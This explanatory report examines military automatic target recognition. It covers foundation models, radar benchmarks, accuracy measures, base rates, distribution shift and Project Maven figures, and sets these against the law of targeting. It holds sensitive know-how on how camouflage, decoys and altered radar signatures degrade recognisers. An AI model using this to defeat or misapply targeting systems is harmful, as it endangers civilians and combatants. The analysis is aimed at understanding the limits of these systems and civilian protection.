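A foundation model is a network that has learned general features from a very large dataset, usually without human labels, and that engineers can adapt to many tasks. The best-known image models learned from photographs on the web. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) tested whether these models work on radar images. He used ten recognition tasks and gave each test image the label of the training image with the most similar features.

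The best model trained on web photographs had nearly 7 billion weights and averaged 34% across the ten tasks. A model with 86 million weights that continued its training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images averaged 62%. Another version, which also trained on 68,000 unlabelled images from ATRNet-STAR, averaged 80%, but seven of the ten tasks came from that dataset. With further adaptation, this version reached 48% on vehicles in new surroundings. However, Shaya explains that the dataset's standard and new-scene tests divide up the same images, so the model had very probably already processed many of the new-scene test images, without their labels. The version that had never trained on the dataset reached 27%, which is a fairer measure of how the model would perform in an unfamiliar place.

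Other researchers have changed what the network learns to predict. A common training method hides parts of an image and makes the network fill them in. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that multiplies the true brightness of each pixel by a random amount, so a network that predicted the true brightness perfectly would still be marked wrong. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SARATR-X-v2*, instead trained their network to predict structures, such as the contrast between neighbouring regions, at six scales. When they added artificial speckle, this training target changed nearly 100 times less than the raw pixels did. They report leading results on twelve radar benchmarks.

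A model that resists speckle can still fail when the scene changes. Shaya tested the earlier SARATR-X and found that it relied on the background more than a network first trained on photographs did. In new scenes, SARATR-X named 17% of vehicles correctly, against 23% for the other network. SARATR-X scored higher on the dataset's own benchmark, so the ranking probably depends on how each team trained the networks. Both did badly in both tests.

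Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, so a user can describe a category in words. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) reviews their use in radar recognition. Some systems attempt "zero-shot" recognition, naming a category without having had labelled radar examples of it. One uses ordinary overhead photographs to help simulate what a vehicle would look like on radar. Most of this work deals with single observations, according to the review. In Shaya's early tests, two vision-language models used without further training performed well below adapted networks on MSTAR. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) applies question answering to MSTAR images, where the vehicle is centred, so the model does not have to find it.

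Infrared images cause similar problems. *IRGPT* (2025) warns that models that treat them as ordinary photographs hallucinate severely, describing things that are not there. *IF-Bench* (2025) tests general-purpose models with 680 questions about 499 infrared images. Processing the images with image-editing software beforehand improved results by up to 7% in relative terms.

A system that lets an operator choose any words as labels can still be closed-set. If the operator types "tank", "truck" and "rocket launcher" and the model scores an image against those three, the list of labels is closed. The paper that introduced the ATRNet-STAR dataset (2025) describes accurate recognition of any target in an open world as unresolved, and says that more than half of radar recognition studies still rely on the MSTAR dataset.

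### Tracking across video frames

Video lets the software analyze the same object in many frames. A tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame from its position and speed, then matches new detections to the predictions. It can also combine the labels from several frames. Suppose the software reports a target only if it detects one at the same place in at least three of five frames. If random flicker has a 10% chance of causing a false detection in each frame, the chance of a false report falls to about 0.9%. A real target with an 80% chance of detection in each frame has a 94% chance of being reported.

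These figures assume that errors in different frames are independent. This assumption is reasonable for sensor noise, but irrigation pipes that look like rocket tubes in one frame will probably look like them in the next. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that a single rock can cause 30 false alarms a second in video. Additional frames help most when they show something new, such as another side of the vehicle or people unloading it.

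### Following a chosen object and searching for one

Tracking software can also follow an object that a person has chosen. When an operator marks the farm truck on the screen, the software stores its position and appearance and searches for it in each new frame, without needing to classify it as a truck. The operator may have chosen the truck because of a radio intercept or an hour of watching the farm, and that reason still applies to the tracked object as long as the software is following the same truck.

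In an autonomous search, the software examines everything in view and selects whatever fits a category, without a person first marking an object. Because it selects objects by their labels, every weakness in the score also affects the selection. Each harmless vehicle it examines is another chance for a false match.

Some systems fall between the two. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes an operator choosing an "assigned target" from a library. This target is a type of object, not a particular one, and the software then looks for objects of that type.

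The software can also go from tracking a target to searching for one. If it loses the farm truck and locks on to a similar one, the operator's reasons for choosing the first truck may not apply to the second. The screen may show the same box and track number throughout. The operator needs to know that the track broke and how the software resumed it to judge whether the original choice still holds.

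## Can an image show that something may lawfully be attacked?

A sharp enough image can show that a vehicle is a T-72, but it generally cannot show that the tank may lawfully be destroyed. That also depends on whose tank it is, what its crew is doing and what else is happening in the battle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* defines a target partly by the function it performs for the adversary, and groups target characteristics under five headings: physical, functional, cognitive and control, environmental, and temporal. A recogniser working from a single image measures mainly the physical characteristics.

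### Positive identification and combat identification

The US military has used two definitions of positive identification. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction on limiting harm to civilians, defines it by the evidence that goes into it. Staff observe and analyse a target's characteristics, using methods such as:

- visual recognition
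- electronic support systems, which pick up a target's radio and radar signals
- techniques for recognising a target that does not cooperate
- identification friend or foe systems, which send a coded challenge and wait for a reply.

The instruction credits this definition to the joint targeting doctrine, but the glossary of the doctrine's 2018 edition gives only the abbreviation, PID.

Rules-of-engagement cards for US ground troops in Iraq defined positive identification by the conclusion a soldier had to reach, a "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019), by a professor of international law and a US Army lawyer, gives this wording.

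A radar classifier is a technique for recognising an uncooperative target, so its label is one of the kinds of evidence the instruction lists. Under the cards' definition, though, the label establishes only part of what the soldier needs to know.

Combat identification is the process of reaching an "accurate characterization of detected objects" that is "sufficient to support an engagement decision". According to the instruction, positive identification draws on both combat identification and friendly force tracking, which follows and reports the movements of a force's own units. The definition sets no level of detail because different decisions need different facts. Each major US command sets its own requirements for positive identification, so evidence that is sufficient in one theatre of war could be insufficient in another.

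### The law behind the standard

Positive identification helps soldiers follow the principle of distinction. This principle requires each side to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct its operations only against the military ones. It appears in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Schmitt and Schauss explain that the country generally accepts the treaty's main targeting rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

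An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An image is most useful for establishing an object's nature, since a tank is military wherever it stands. "Use" means what people are doing with the object now, and "purpose" means what they intend to do with it later. The military advantage of an attack depends on the rest of the battle. In an example from Schmitt and Schauss, enemy troops will at some point cross a remote bridge, but it is unclear whether destroying it would affect their operations. A better photograph of the bridge would not answer that question.

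Armed forces may generally attack enemy soldiers at any time, but they may attack civilians only "for such time" as those civilians take a direct part in hostilities. A farmer loses his protection while he is firing a mortar, but lawyers disagree about when that period begins and ends. They also disagree about which members of armed groups may be attacked. Schmitt and Schauss consider any member a lawful target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross limits this to members with a continuous combat function. Under the Red Cross's view, a group's full-time cook would be a civilian.

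A soldier who is a lawful target can also quickly become a protected person. Article 41 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left unable to fight, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

Buildings can change status too. Under the 2015 instruction, a school loses its protection if the enemy stores weapons in it. A hospital that the enemy misuses may lose its protection only after a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, has been ignored. An image might show a mortar on a hospital roof, but not whether anyone had given the warning.

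Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define feasible precautions as those that are practically possible given the information reasonably available and all the circumstances, both military and humanitarian. Another look is probably feasible if a drone can safely circle the farm truck again before anyone has to decide, even if the software's score is high, but there may be no time for one if the suspected launcher seems about to fire.

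### Cases of doubt

Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. When in doubt, the attacker must also presume that the enemy is not using a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, for military action.

The diplomats who negotiated the treaty between 1974 and 1977 did not settle how much doubt triggers these rules. They rejected a Belgian and British proposal to presume that a person was a civilian until there were reasonable grounds to think he was about to commit a hostile act. Britain's military manual later limited the rule to cases of "substantial doubt" and added that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. Schmitt and Schauss conclude from state practice that some doubt is acceptable, but that does not settle how much.

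NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) presumes that objects that normally have a civilian purpose are civilian. The United States rejected the presumption altogether in a formal reservation, stating that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" and that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. Schmitt and Schauss say the United States recorded no such objection to the 2016 edition, which also presumed that objects were civilian, and they consider the American view of customary law incorrect.

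Even before 2023, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations" about a target's status. In July 2023 the department revised it to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The 2021 reservation is therefore not a reliable guide to later American policy.

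These rules affect what a commander may do when recognition software labels an object "unknown". Under a presumption of civilian status, a truck with that label stays protected until somebody finds evidence that it is a military objective. Under the position the United States took in 2021, the commander would weigh the available information in good faith, without a legal presumption either way. In both cases, the commander would need a positive reason to attack, and an "unknown" label is not one.

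### Same pixels, different facts

Software that works only from an image cannot give different answers for two identical images. If the right answers differ because of a fact the images don't show, the software will get one of them wrong. Allegiance, intent, function and protected status can all be facts of this kind.

| In the image | A legitimate target if | Not a legitimate target if |
|---|---|---|
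| A T-72 | An enemy crew is operating it | The crew is friendly |
| A person digging beside a road | He is burying a bomb | He is mending a drain |
| An armed man walking towards an insurgent camp | He belongs to the group | He carries a gun for protection against robbers |
| A house | The enemy keeps weapons in it | The enemy has moved out for good |
| Civilians around an ammunition store | They came to block an attack | The enemy forced or tricked them into coming |

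The examples of the digger, the armed man and the house are adapted from Schmitt and Schauss. The civilians around the ammunition store are human shields. Under the 2015 instruction, those who volunteer count as direct participants in hostilities. Some lawyers reject that rule, but anyone who applies it has to know why the people are there.

The T-72 allows an exact calculation. Suppose that 30% of the T-72s in a sector are friendly and unmarked, the rest are hostile, and a recogniser names the model correctly every time. A gunner who treats every T-72 as hostile will be wrong 30% of the time. In general, if p is the share of hostile vehicles among those that look the same, the lowest error rate that anyone can achieve from appearance alone is

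lowest error rate = the smaller of p and 1 − p

Here p is 0.7, so the lowest possible error rate is 30%. Treating every T-72 as friendly would be wrong 70% of the time. As in the earlier example of a mixed sector, a better recogniser would not help, because the rate depends only on the mix of friendly and hostile tanks in the sector. If most of the friendly tanks withdrew and left a 5% share, the gunner's error rate would fall to 5% with the same software.

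Firing on a friendly tank also differs from firing on a farmer, because the principle of distinction protects civilians but not a force's own armour. The gunner would have failed to make a positive identification without necessarily breaking that principle, so the 30% misidentification rate should not be read as a rate of unlawful attacks.

The calculation assumes that the two groups of tanks look exactly alike, but in real images a tank's position, the direction of its gun and the vehicles around it may suggest which side it belongs to. A network that learned these patterns could do better than 30%. However, the patterns can fail when the front line moves or a retreating unit turns round, and a network trained on last month's images may not have learned the new patterns.

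### What other evidence adds

Armed forces rarely have to rely on one image, and other evidence can supply some of the missing facts. Transponders address the T-72 problem most directly. Suppose 30 of the 100 T-72s in the sector are friendly, and 24 of those have working transponders that reply to a challenge. If no enemy tank can give the correct reply, the gunner can rule out those 24. Of the 76 that don't reply, 6 are friendly, so treating them all as hostile would be wrong about 8% of the time.

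The remaining 8% comes from treating silence as proof of hostility. A tank may be silent because its transponder is broken or its crew belongs to an ally with different equipment. Civilian vehicles do not normally carry military transponders, so the farm truck's silence is no evidence that it is hostile. Similarly, a map of friendly units can help to rule out friendly forces but cannot show that everything else is an enemy.

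Markings can help show in an image whether something may lawfully be attacked. Crews can paint recognition symbols on their tanks, and the red cross and red crescent mark people, places and equipment that the law protects. These markings work only if the sensor can detect them. Mud can cover them, and paint may not show in a radar or infrared image. A dirty or missing emblem does not remove an ambulance's legal protection.

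Using several sensors helps if they measure different things. A photograph and a radar image that both show a T-72 make the tank's type more certain, but they may add nothing about which side it belongs to. An intercepted radio message from the crew could establish the side without showing the type. The age of the evidence also matters. Schmitt and Schauss compare live drone video of an insurgent commander entering a building with an informant's report, several days old, that he will be there. The video makes it more certain that he is inside, although somebody still has to establish that the man in the video is the commander.

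Pattern-of-life analysis studies what people do in a place over time. A few days of video might show that the man beside the road comes back with drainpipes, or that no children attend a school where lorries arrive every night. The 2015 instruction recommends this kind of analysis to help determine whether human shields are there voluntarily. It provides evidence about function and intent, which a single image often lacks. But it takes time, and an analyst still has to interpret the behaviour, because the lorries might be delivering food to families sheltering in the school.

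No-strike lists record places and other entities that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. A clinic may look like an office block from above, but staff can identify it by checking its coordinates against the list. The regional US commands maintain these lists, and the instruction encourages civilian agencies and allies to report their own locations. But a list protects only what somebody has entered correctly, and it will not normally include a farm truck or a family that moved into an empty warehouse the day before. Absence from the list does not make something a lawful target.

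Information about buildings also goes out of date, because a building's use can change in an afternoon. Under the instruction, commands were to use images no more than 90 days old when estimating harm to civilians near a target, or up to 180 days old with a waiver if intelligence showed no sign of change.

Even complete information may not settle a building's status. For example, an enemy might run a command post in a hospital that still treats patients. Under the NATO text that the United States quoted in another of its reservations, the hospital would keep its protected status and count as "dual use". The United States replied that objects "are either military objectives or they are not", and that military use removes the protected status. Officers from two allied countries could therefore agree on every fact about the hospital but disagree about its status. Both would also have to consider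 the warning requirement and the expected harm to patients.

People often lack the same information that the software lacks. An analyst watching the same silent video cannot see which army a tank belongs to either, and software could also be given transponder replies and no-strike lists. The same-pixels argument therefore supports getting better evidence, but does not by itself show that a person would decide better than a machine. A person may be able to telephone the neighbouring unit or ask for another day of surveillance, but this helps only if they have the time and authority, and if whoever they ask knows the answer.

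### Objects and people

The same-pixels argument is weakest for objects that are military by nature. An active enemy air-defence radar is nearly always a lawful target because it threatens aircraft, has little or no civilian use, and destroying it will usually bring a clear military advantage. Its transmissions can reveal its type and show that it is working. If only the enemy operates that type, they also indicate that the radar belongs to the enemy. Recognising such a radar therefore gives an attacker most of the information needed to establish its legal status.

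Correctly identifying a radar's model does not settle whether the radar may lawfully be attacked. If both sides operate the same model, the label does not show whose radar it is, as with the T-72. The people who operate the radar may also have surrendered. Proportionality is a separate rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the label does not show how many people live in the flats beside the radar.

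Objects that are military only because of their use, such as the farm truck or a house full of weapons, are harder to judge from an image. A recogniser can identify the object correctly without establishing its legal status. An attacker also needs evidence of how people are using it or intend to use it.

Appearance is an even less reliable guide with people than with vehicles. A uniform is the closest equivalent to a vehicle's type, but a wounded soldier wears the same uniform as one who is fighting. A civilian's status depends on conduct, which can change in seconds. Software can detect a rifle, but the person holding it could be a fighter, a police officer or a shepherd guarding his animals.

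An image may be better at showing a reason not to attack than at showing that an attack is lawful. Raised hands or a red cross on a vehicle can be enough to make an attacker stop and check, but the absence of either would not justify an attack. Designers could therefore require less evidence for a warning that a person may be protected than for a report that someone is a target.

### How certain does an attacker have to be?

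The law does not set the required certainty as a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss argue that it varies with the circumstances, and they criticise the word "positive" in "positive identification" for suggesting a fixed threshold. Guidance the Red Cross published in 2009 also takes account of circumstances, including the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm a mistake would cause.

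Schmitt and Schauss express their view as a comparison between the expected value of an attack and the expected harm from misidentifying the target. In slightly simplified notation, the attack passes if

E × (p × k × n) > H × ((1 − p) × k)

E is the value of the military effect the attacker wants, and H is the weight given to the harm if the target turns out to be civilian. The term p is the probability that the identification is correct, and k is the probability that the weapon destroys its target. The term n measures how closely that destruction is connected to the desired effect. Killing a commander, for example, may do little to disrupt a group that can replace him at once.

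If k is the same on both sides, it cancels out. If destroying the target is also certain to produce the desired effect, n is 1, and the condition becomes

p > H ÷ (H + E)

Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that the farm truck is an enemy rocket launcher, and the harm from hitting an innocent farmer has a weight of 3. If the suspected launcher is about to fire on a town, stopping it might have a value of 9. The required certainty is then 3 ÷ (3 + 9), or 25%, so 70% is enough. If it is driving away without ammunition, destroying it might have a value of 1. The required certainty then rises to 75%, so the attack no longer meets it, even though the image and the 70% are the same.

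These values are invented. Schmitt and Schauss intend their formula as a way of thinking about the decision and warn against using it to calculate an answer, since nobody can measure such things precisely. The result of 25% is also problematic, because at that level of certainty the truck is three times as likely to be harmless as to be a launcher. Schmitt and Schauss do require an attacker to have more than speculation to go on, but they do not say how much more.

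Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, sets a higher minimum. He would require the evidence that a person is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that the person is protected, however valuable the target. Above that minimum, he too would let the required certainty vary. He reasons that killing an innocent person by mistake is morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports ideas from outside the law. But Haque's minimum is easier to reconcile with the Protocol's rule on doubt, since it is hard to see how an attacker could treat someone as a civilian in case of doubt and also attack when the person is probably one.

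Governments can set stricter standards than the law requires, which Schmitt and Schauss treat as policy choices. In 2013, for example, the United States required "near certainty" about the target and the absence of civilian casualties for counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields.

A fixed cut-off in recognition software cannot replace this judgement. An engineer who sets the cut-off at 0.9 does so before anyone knows whether the truck is about to fire or who is standing beside it. The score also differs from p, because even a perfectly calibrated score for "rocket launcher" does not account for whose launcher it is.

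## How accurate are these systems, and when does accuracy fall?

Recognition software mislabels some objects even when the correct label depends only on appearance. Its error rate depends on the vehicles, the landscape, the weather and the position of the sensor, and on which mistakes the testers count. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the test.

### Measures of accuracy

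Testers run the software on images in which they already know where the targets are, then compare its reports with their own list. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the standard formulas. The probability of detection is the share of the listed targets that the software found:

probability of detection = correct detections ÷ true targets

This figure has little use by itself, since software that reported a target at every pixel would detect all of them. Testers also have to count false alarms, which are reports that match no target on the list:

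probability of false alarm = false alarms ÷ opportunities for a false alarm

When the software sorts a fixed set of cut-out images, each image without a target is one opportunity for a false alarm. A continuous landscape has no natural number of opportunities, so engineers often state a false alarm rate, such as false alarms per square kilometre or per hour.

An operator looking at a report cannot use either probability directly, because both start from knowing what the object really is. The operator needs the report reliability, which machine-learning researchers call precision:

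report reliability = correct detections ÷ all detections reported

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the probability of false alarm at every threshold, showing how reducing missed targets increases false alarms. If two recognisers' curves cross, which one is better depends on how many false alarms a commander can tolerate. Researchers often reduce a curve to the area beneath it, but curves with different shapes can have the same area. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, drew a similar curve using a count of false alarms, which allowed the US Air Force to score people and software on the same infrared video.

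The testers' rules can also change the result. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, testers may exclude from the score targets that are mostly hidden, half outside the image or under camouflage netting. If the software finds 72 of 80 uncovered tanks and none of 20 under netting, its probability of detection is 90% under that rule, but 72% for a commander who wants to know about all 100 tanks.

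A confusion matrix shows which categories the software mixes up. Each row is a true category and each column is a reported one. In this invented example, testers showed the software 100 vehicles of each kind:

| True category | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Reported as armoured personnel carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 85 | 3 | 12 |
| Truck | 4 | 94 | 2 |
| Armoured personnel carrier | 20 | 5 | 75 |

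The correct labels lie on the diagonal, so the probability of correct classification is (85 + 94 + 75) ÷ 300, or about 85%. When the software reported a tank, it was correct 78% of the time (85 of 109 reports).

Both results depend on the rows having equal totals. If the software has the same error rate for each type of vehicle in an area with 280 trucks, 10 tanks and 10 carriers, its overall classification rate rises to 93%, because most of the vehicles are trucks, which it classifies well. But it reports about 22 tanks, of which only 8 or 9 are real, so the share of "tank" reports that are correct falls to 39%.

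### Base rates

True targets are usually rare among the objects the software examines. When their share, called the base rate, is low, most of the software's target reports can be wrong even if it performs well by other measures.

Suppose the software examines 10,000 vehicles in a district, and 50 of them are rocket launchers. It detects 90% of the launchers and wrongly reports 2% of the other vehicles as launchers. That gives 45 true reports and, from the 9,950 harmless vehicles, 199 false ones. Only 45 of the 244 reports are right, or about 18%. In general, if b is the base rate, P_D the probability of detection and P_FA the probability of false alarm,

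report reliability = (b × P_D) ÷ (b × P_D + (1 − b) × P_FA)

A manufacturer could truthfully call this software 98% accurate, since it classifies 9,796 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly. Software that never reported a launcher would miss every one, yet it would be 99.5% accurate by the same measure.

Better detection would improve reliability only slightly here. Even if the software found all 50 launchers, only 20% of its reports would be right. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise reliability to 69%, because nearly all the wrong reports come from the large number of harmless vehicles.

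Moving the software to another place can change the reliability of its reports more than improving the software would. In an army's staging area with 500 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, it would make 450 true reports and 10 false ones, so 98% of its reports would be right. A test with equal numbers of targets and harmless vehicles resembles the staging area, so it is a poor guide to how reliable the reports would be in the district unless somebody recalculates the result using the district's base rate.

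### What a test result predicts

The formula above assumes that the software will detect 90% of launchers in the district because it did so in testing. *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that a measured probability is "not an unqualified prediction about the future" and predicts later performance only as far as the later data resemble the test data. Strictly, the training and test images should both be random samples of the images that the software will process in use. Armed forces can rarely arrange this, because they do not know where they will fight next and have limited access to enemy vehicles.

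Engineers call everything that can change a recogniser's performance its operating conditions. They include damage to the target, the angle of the sensor, the weather and the software settings. Testers can group their images by these conditions and report each group's results separately, because an overall average can hide poor accuracy in some conditions. If nine tenths of the test images show daylight, a recogniser that names 95% of vehicles correctly by day and 50% by night scores about 90% overall, but a crew flying at night would get only 50% accuracy.

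The chapter's examples of easily overlooked differences between test and field conditions include dead insects on the window in front of an infrared sensor, aircraft vibration, and background data, such as the sensor's position, that arrive less often or less accurately in the field. Statistical error bars do not cover such differences, because they describe the uncertainty within one controlled experiment. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use.

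### Benchmark results

For decades, researchers measured progress on the MSTAR radar images. In the usual test, which Shaya describes, networks train on 3,671 images from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and then label 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks label about 99% correctly. But the vehicles sit in the centre of each image on flat grassland, and most of the public images come from one location, so the test contains very little distribution shift.

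*ATRNet-STAR* reports on a harder dataset, which a Chinese team collected between 2023 and 2024. The team used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck in a city, a factory, woodland, a sandstone area and bare soil. The paper gives the total as 194,324 images, though Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems. The team tested ten classification methods. In the standard test, they divided the images at random into training and test sets. In the others, they changed one condition between training and testing. Guessing would give 2.5% accuracy in each test that uses all 40 types.

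| Change between training and testing | Best of ten methods | Worst of ten methods |
|---|---|---|
| None (random division) | 96.4% | 76.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 60.9% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% | 49.0% |
| Downward angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 43.1% | 21.8% |
| Scene: trained on open ground, tested in city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 12.9% |
| Direction of view: trained on a sixth of the circle, tested on the rest | 29.0% | 14.9% |

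The networks performed fairly well with a different radar signal but badly with a different place or viewpoint. A detection test, in which the software also had to find the vehicles, showed the same pattern. The best score fell from 95.5 to 37.2 out of 100 when the scene changed.

SARATR-X, the radar foundation model, came first in the standard test but fifth in new scenes. HDANet, a network that also learned to separate vehicles from their surroundings, rose from fifth to first. An armed force that chose its software by the standard score alone would have chosen wrongly for a deployment somewhere new. Zhou and colleagues criticise researchers across the field for relying on single accuracy figures and not assessing how well their methods generalise.

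The team designed the changed conditions to be severe, and a military programme would normally collect images from more than a sixth of the possible directions. The standard score, by contrast, is probably too high. Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and a random division puts many of these in both the training and test sets. Accuracy in the field could lie anywhere between the top and bottom scores in the table, depending on how closely the training images match the mission.

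Newer methods have not closed the gap. Inkawhich's radar foundation model reached only 27% accuracy in new scenes when its general training included no images from this dataset.

### Background shortcuts

Shaya's test on MSTAR images with the vehicles blanked out showed that a network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it. If the people collecting the data parked each vehicle in its own spot, the ground texture of that spot would appear with the vehicle's label in every image. Nobody outside the original programme can check whether they did, because the details of the collection are not public.

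A network that takes such a shortcut may still use the vehicle. Shaya found that a network trained and tested on MSTAR vehicles with most of their surroundings blanked out scored 98.5%, so the vehicle alone contains enough information. In an earlier experiment that Shaya recounts, researchers trained a network on complete images. Removing the surroundings from the test images cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as removing the vehicle, which cut it to 27%.

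*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) used Shapley values, a method of dividing the credit for a result among the things that contributed to it, and found that the networks had fitted to properties of the background, such as its texture. Because MSTAR's training and test images have similar backgrounds, this reliance on the background raises the test score and normally goes unnoticed.

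In *ATRNet-STAR*, the change of scene exposes it. Shaya trained one network on complete images from open ground, another on images with the vehicle removed, and a third on images with most of the background removed:

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

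The same training set was enough for 96.8% accuracy in familiar places (first row), which helps to rule out a shortage of training images as the main reason for the fall. In new scenes, hiding the background raised accuracy by eight points (first and third rows), which shows that the background had been lowering it.

Even so, the network given only a square around the vehicle was wrong more than two thirds of the time, so the background shortcut explains only part of the fall in accuracy. Some of the surroundings also stayed visible, because Shaya's square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was about 45.

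### New places, angles and weather

A vehicle's radar image changes with its surroundings. A building or roadside tree can block the radar and leave the vehicle in shadow. Radar places echoes by their distance from the antenna, so a tall tree, whose top is closer to the drone than its base, appears to lean towards the drone. This effect, called layover, may cover a vehicle parked in front of the tree. Woodland was among the hardest scenes in the *ATRNet-STAR* tests, where SARATR-X named only 2.7% of the vehicles correctly.

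Viewing angle has a similarly large effect. Shaya gave every network the same number of training images, 230 for each type of vehicle, and changed only their angles. Networks averaged 57% accuracy when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Changing the angle alters the length of shadows and which parts of the vehicle send back the strongest echoes. This may explain the losses, though Shaya did not test it.

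A network trained only on images taken at 30 degrees correctly named 71% of vehicles seen at 45 degrees. Replacing half of its training images with ones taken at 15 degrees lowered this to 64%, because the more varied set had fewer images close to 45 degrees. The result might be different with many more images at every angle.

The effect of weather is harder to assess from these benchmarks. The *ATRNet-STAR* team flew mostly at night in light wind, without rain or snow, and kept the vehicles apart, so its results give no evidence about accuracy on wet ground or among closely parked vehicles. Weather affects infrared more than radar, including when people interpret the images. Turner showed twelve people infrared video from low passes over military vehicles. They detected fewer vehicles at longer range, and the decline was steeper in humid air, which absorbs more of the heat radiation.

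### Unfamiliar objects, camouflage and decoys

Software can also fail on a familiar vehicle in an unfamiliar state. A tank that has lost its turret no longer has the outline of a tank, and the 1997 classifier rejected a T-72 because of its fuel drums, a much smaller change. Gaps in the library usually lead the software to name some other vehicle. Shaya points out that the user may not suspect anything, because the system performs well on the vehicles that the library does contain. In the experiment with the widest gap in angles, the system named 69% of those vehicles correctly.

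An enemy may cause distribution shift deliberately. The effects of camouflage, decoys and altered patterns differ, and the earlier example of 50 launchers among 10,000 vehicles helps to separate them:

- Camouflage makes the software miss targets. If it halved the detection rate to 45%, the number of true reports would fall from 45 to about 22. The 199 false reports would remain, so report reliability would also fall, from 18% to about 10%.
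- Decoys add false reports. Fifty decoys that the software reported as often as real launchers would lower reliability only slightly in the district, from 18% to 16%. In the staging area, where reports had been 98% reliable, 500 such decoys would lower it to about 49%.
- Altered patterns can make the software give a target the wrong name, sometimes with a high score. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* cites research in which small changes to a target's radar appearance were enough to affect a network.

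A normal test cannot show how often the software will fail in these cases. It measures the failure rate on the data the testers happened to collect, whereas an opponent looks for conditions in which the software fails and then recreates them. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists neglect of enemy tactics, countermeasures and decoys among the reasons a test result may not carry over to operations.

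### Figures from military use

Few accuracy figures from armed forces are public. Most are old, and it is seldom clear exactly what they measure. The best-known figure comes from a 2021 US Air Force experiment, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence official in the service, described in Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental recogniser had worked well when looking for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor at an oblique angle. When the Air Force had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, pointed almost straight down, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was about 90%.

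Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed, but the large fall in accuracy after a change of angle agrees with Shaya's results. A later Air Force Times article describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test and did not present the figure as typical of combat. The gap between 25% accuracy and 90% confidence is a failure of calibration, and an operator who saw the high confidence scores would have had no warning of the errors.

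Most of the other figures concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video and which later produced the Maven Smart System. Accounts of its accuracy in the first months differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed a report that the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says that more than half of the early detections were wrong.

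The two claims may refer to different measures. Software that found 80 of 100 people and vehicles and also made 100 false reports would have a detection rate of 80%, but only 44% of its reports would be correct. The 80% figure could also have come from easier footage.

In a comparison Bloomberg published in 2024, as reported by the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, with Maven's rate falling to 30% in snow. These figures cover only actual tanks, so they do not measure how often the soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank.

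*Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, gives further examples of distribution shift. The success rate of models fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the software performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Long after the US military had deployed it there, it produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre.

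At a rate of 10 false reports per square kilometre, the software would produce 1,000 false reports over an area of 100 square kilometres. If the area held 50 real targets and the software found 45 of them, about 4% of its reports would be correct. The actual share would depend on the number of targets, and an intelligence unit can remove many false reports by checking them against other evidence.

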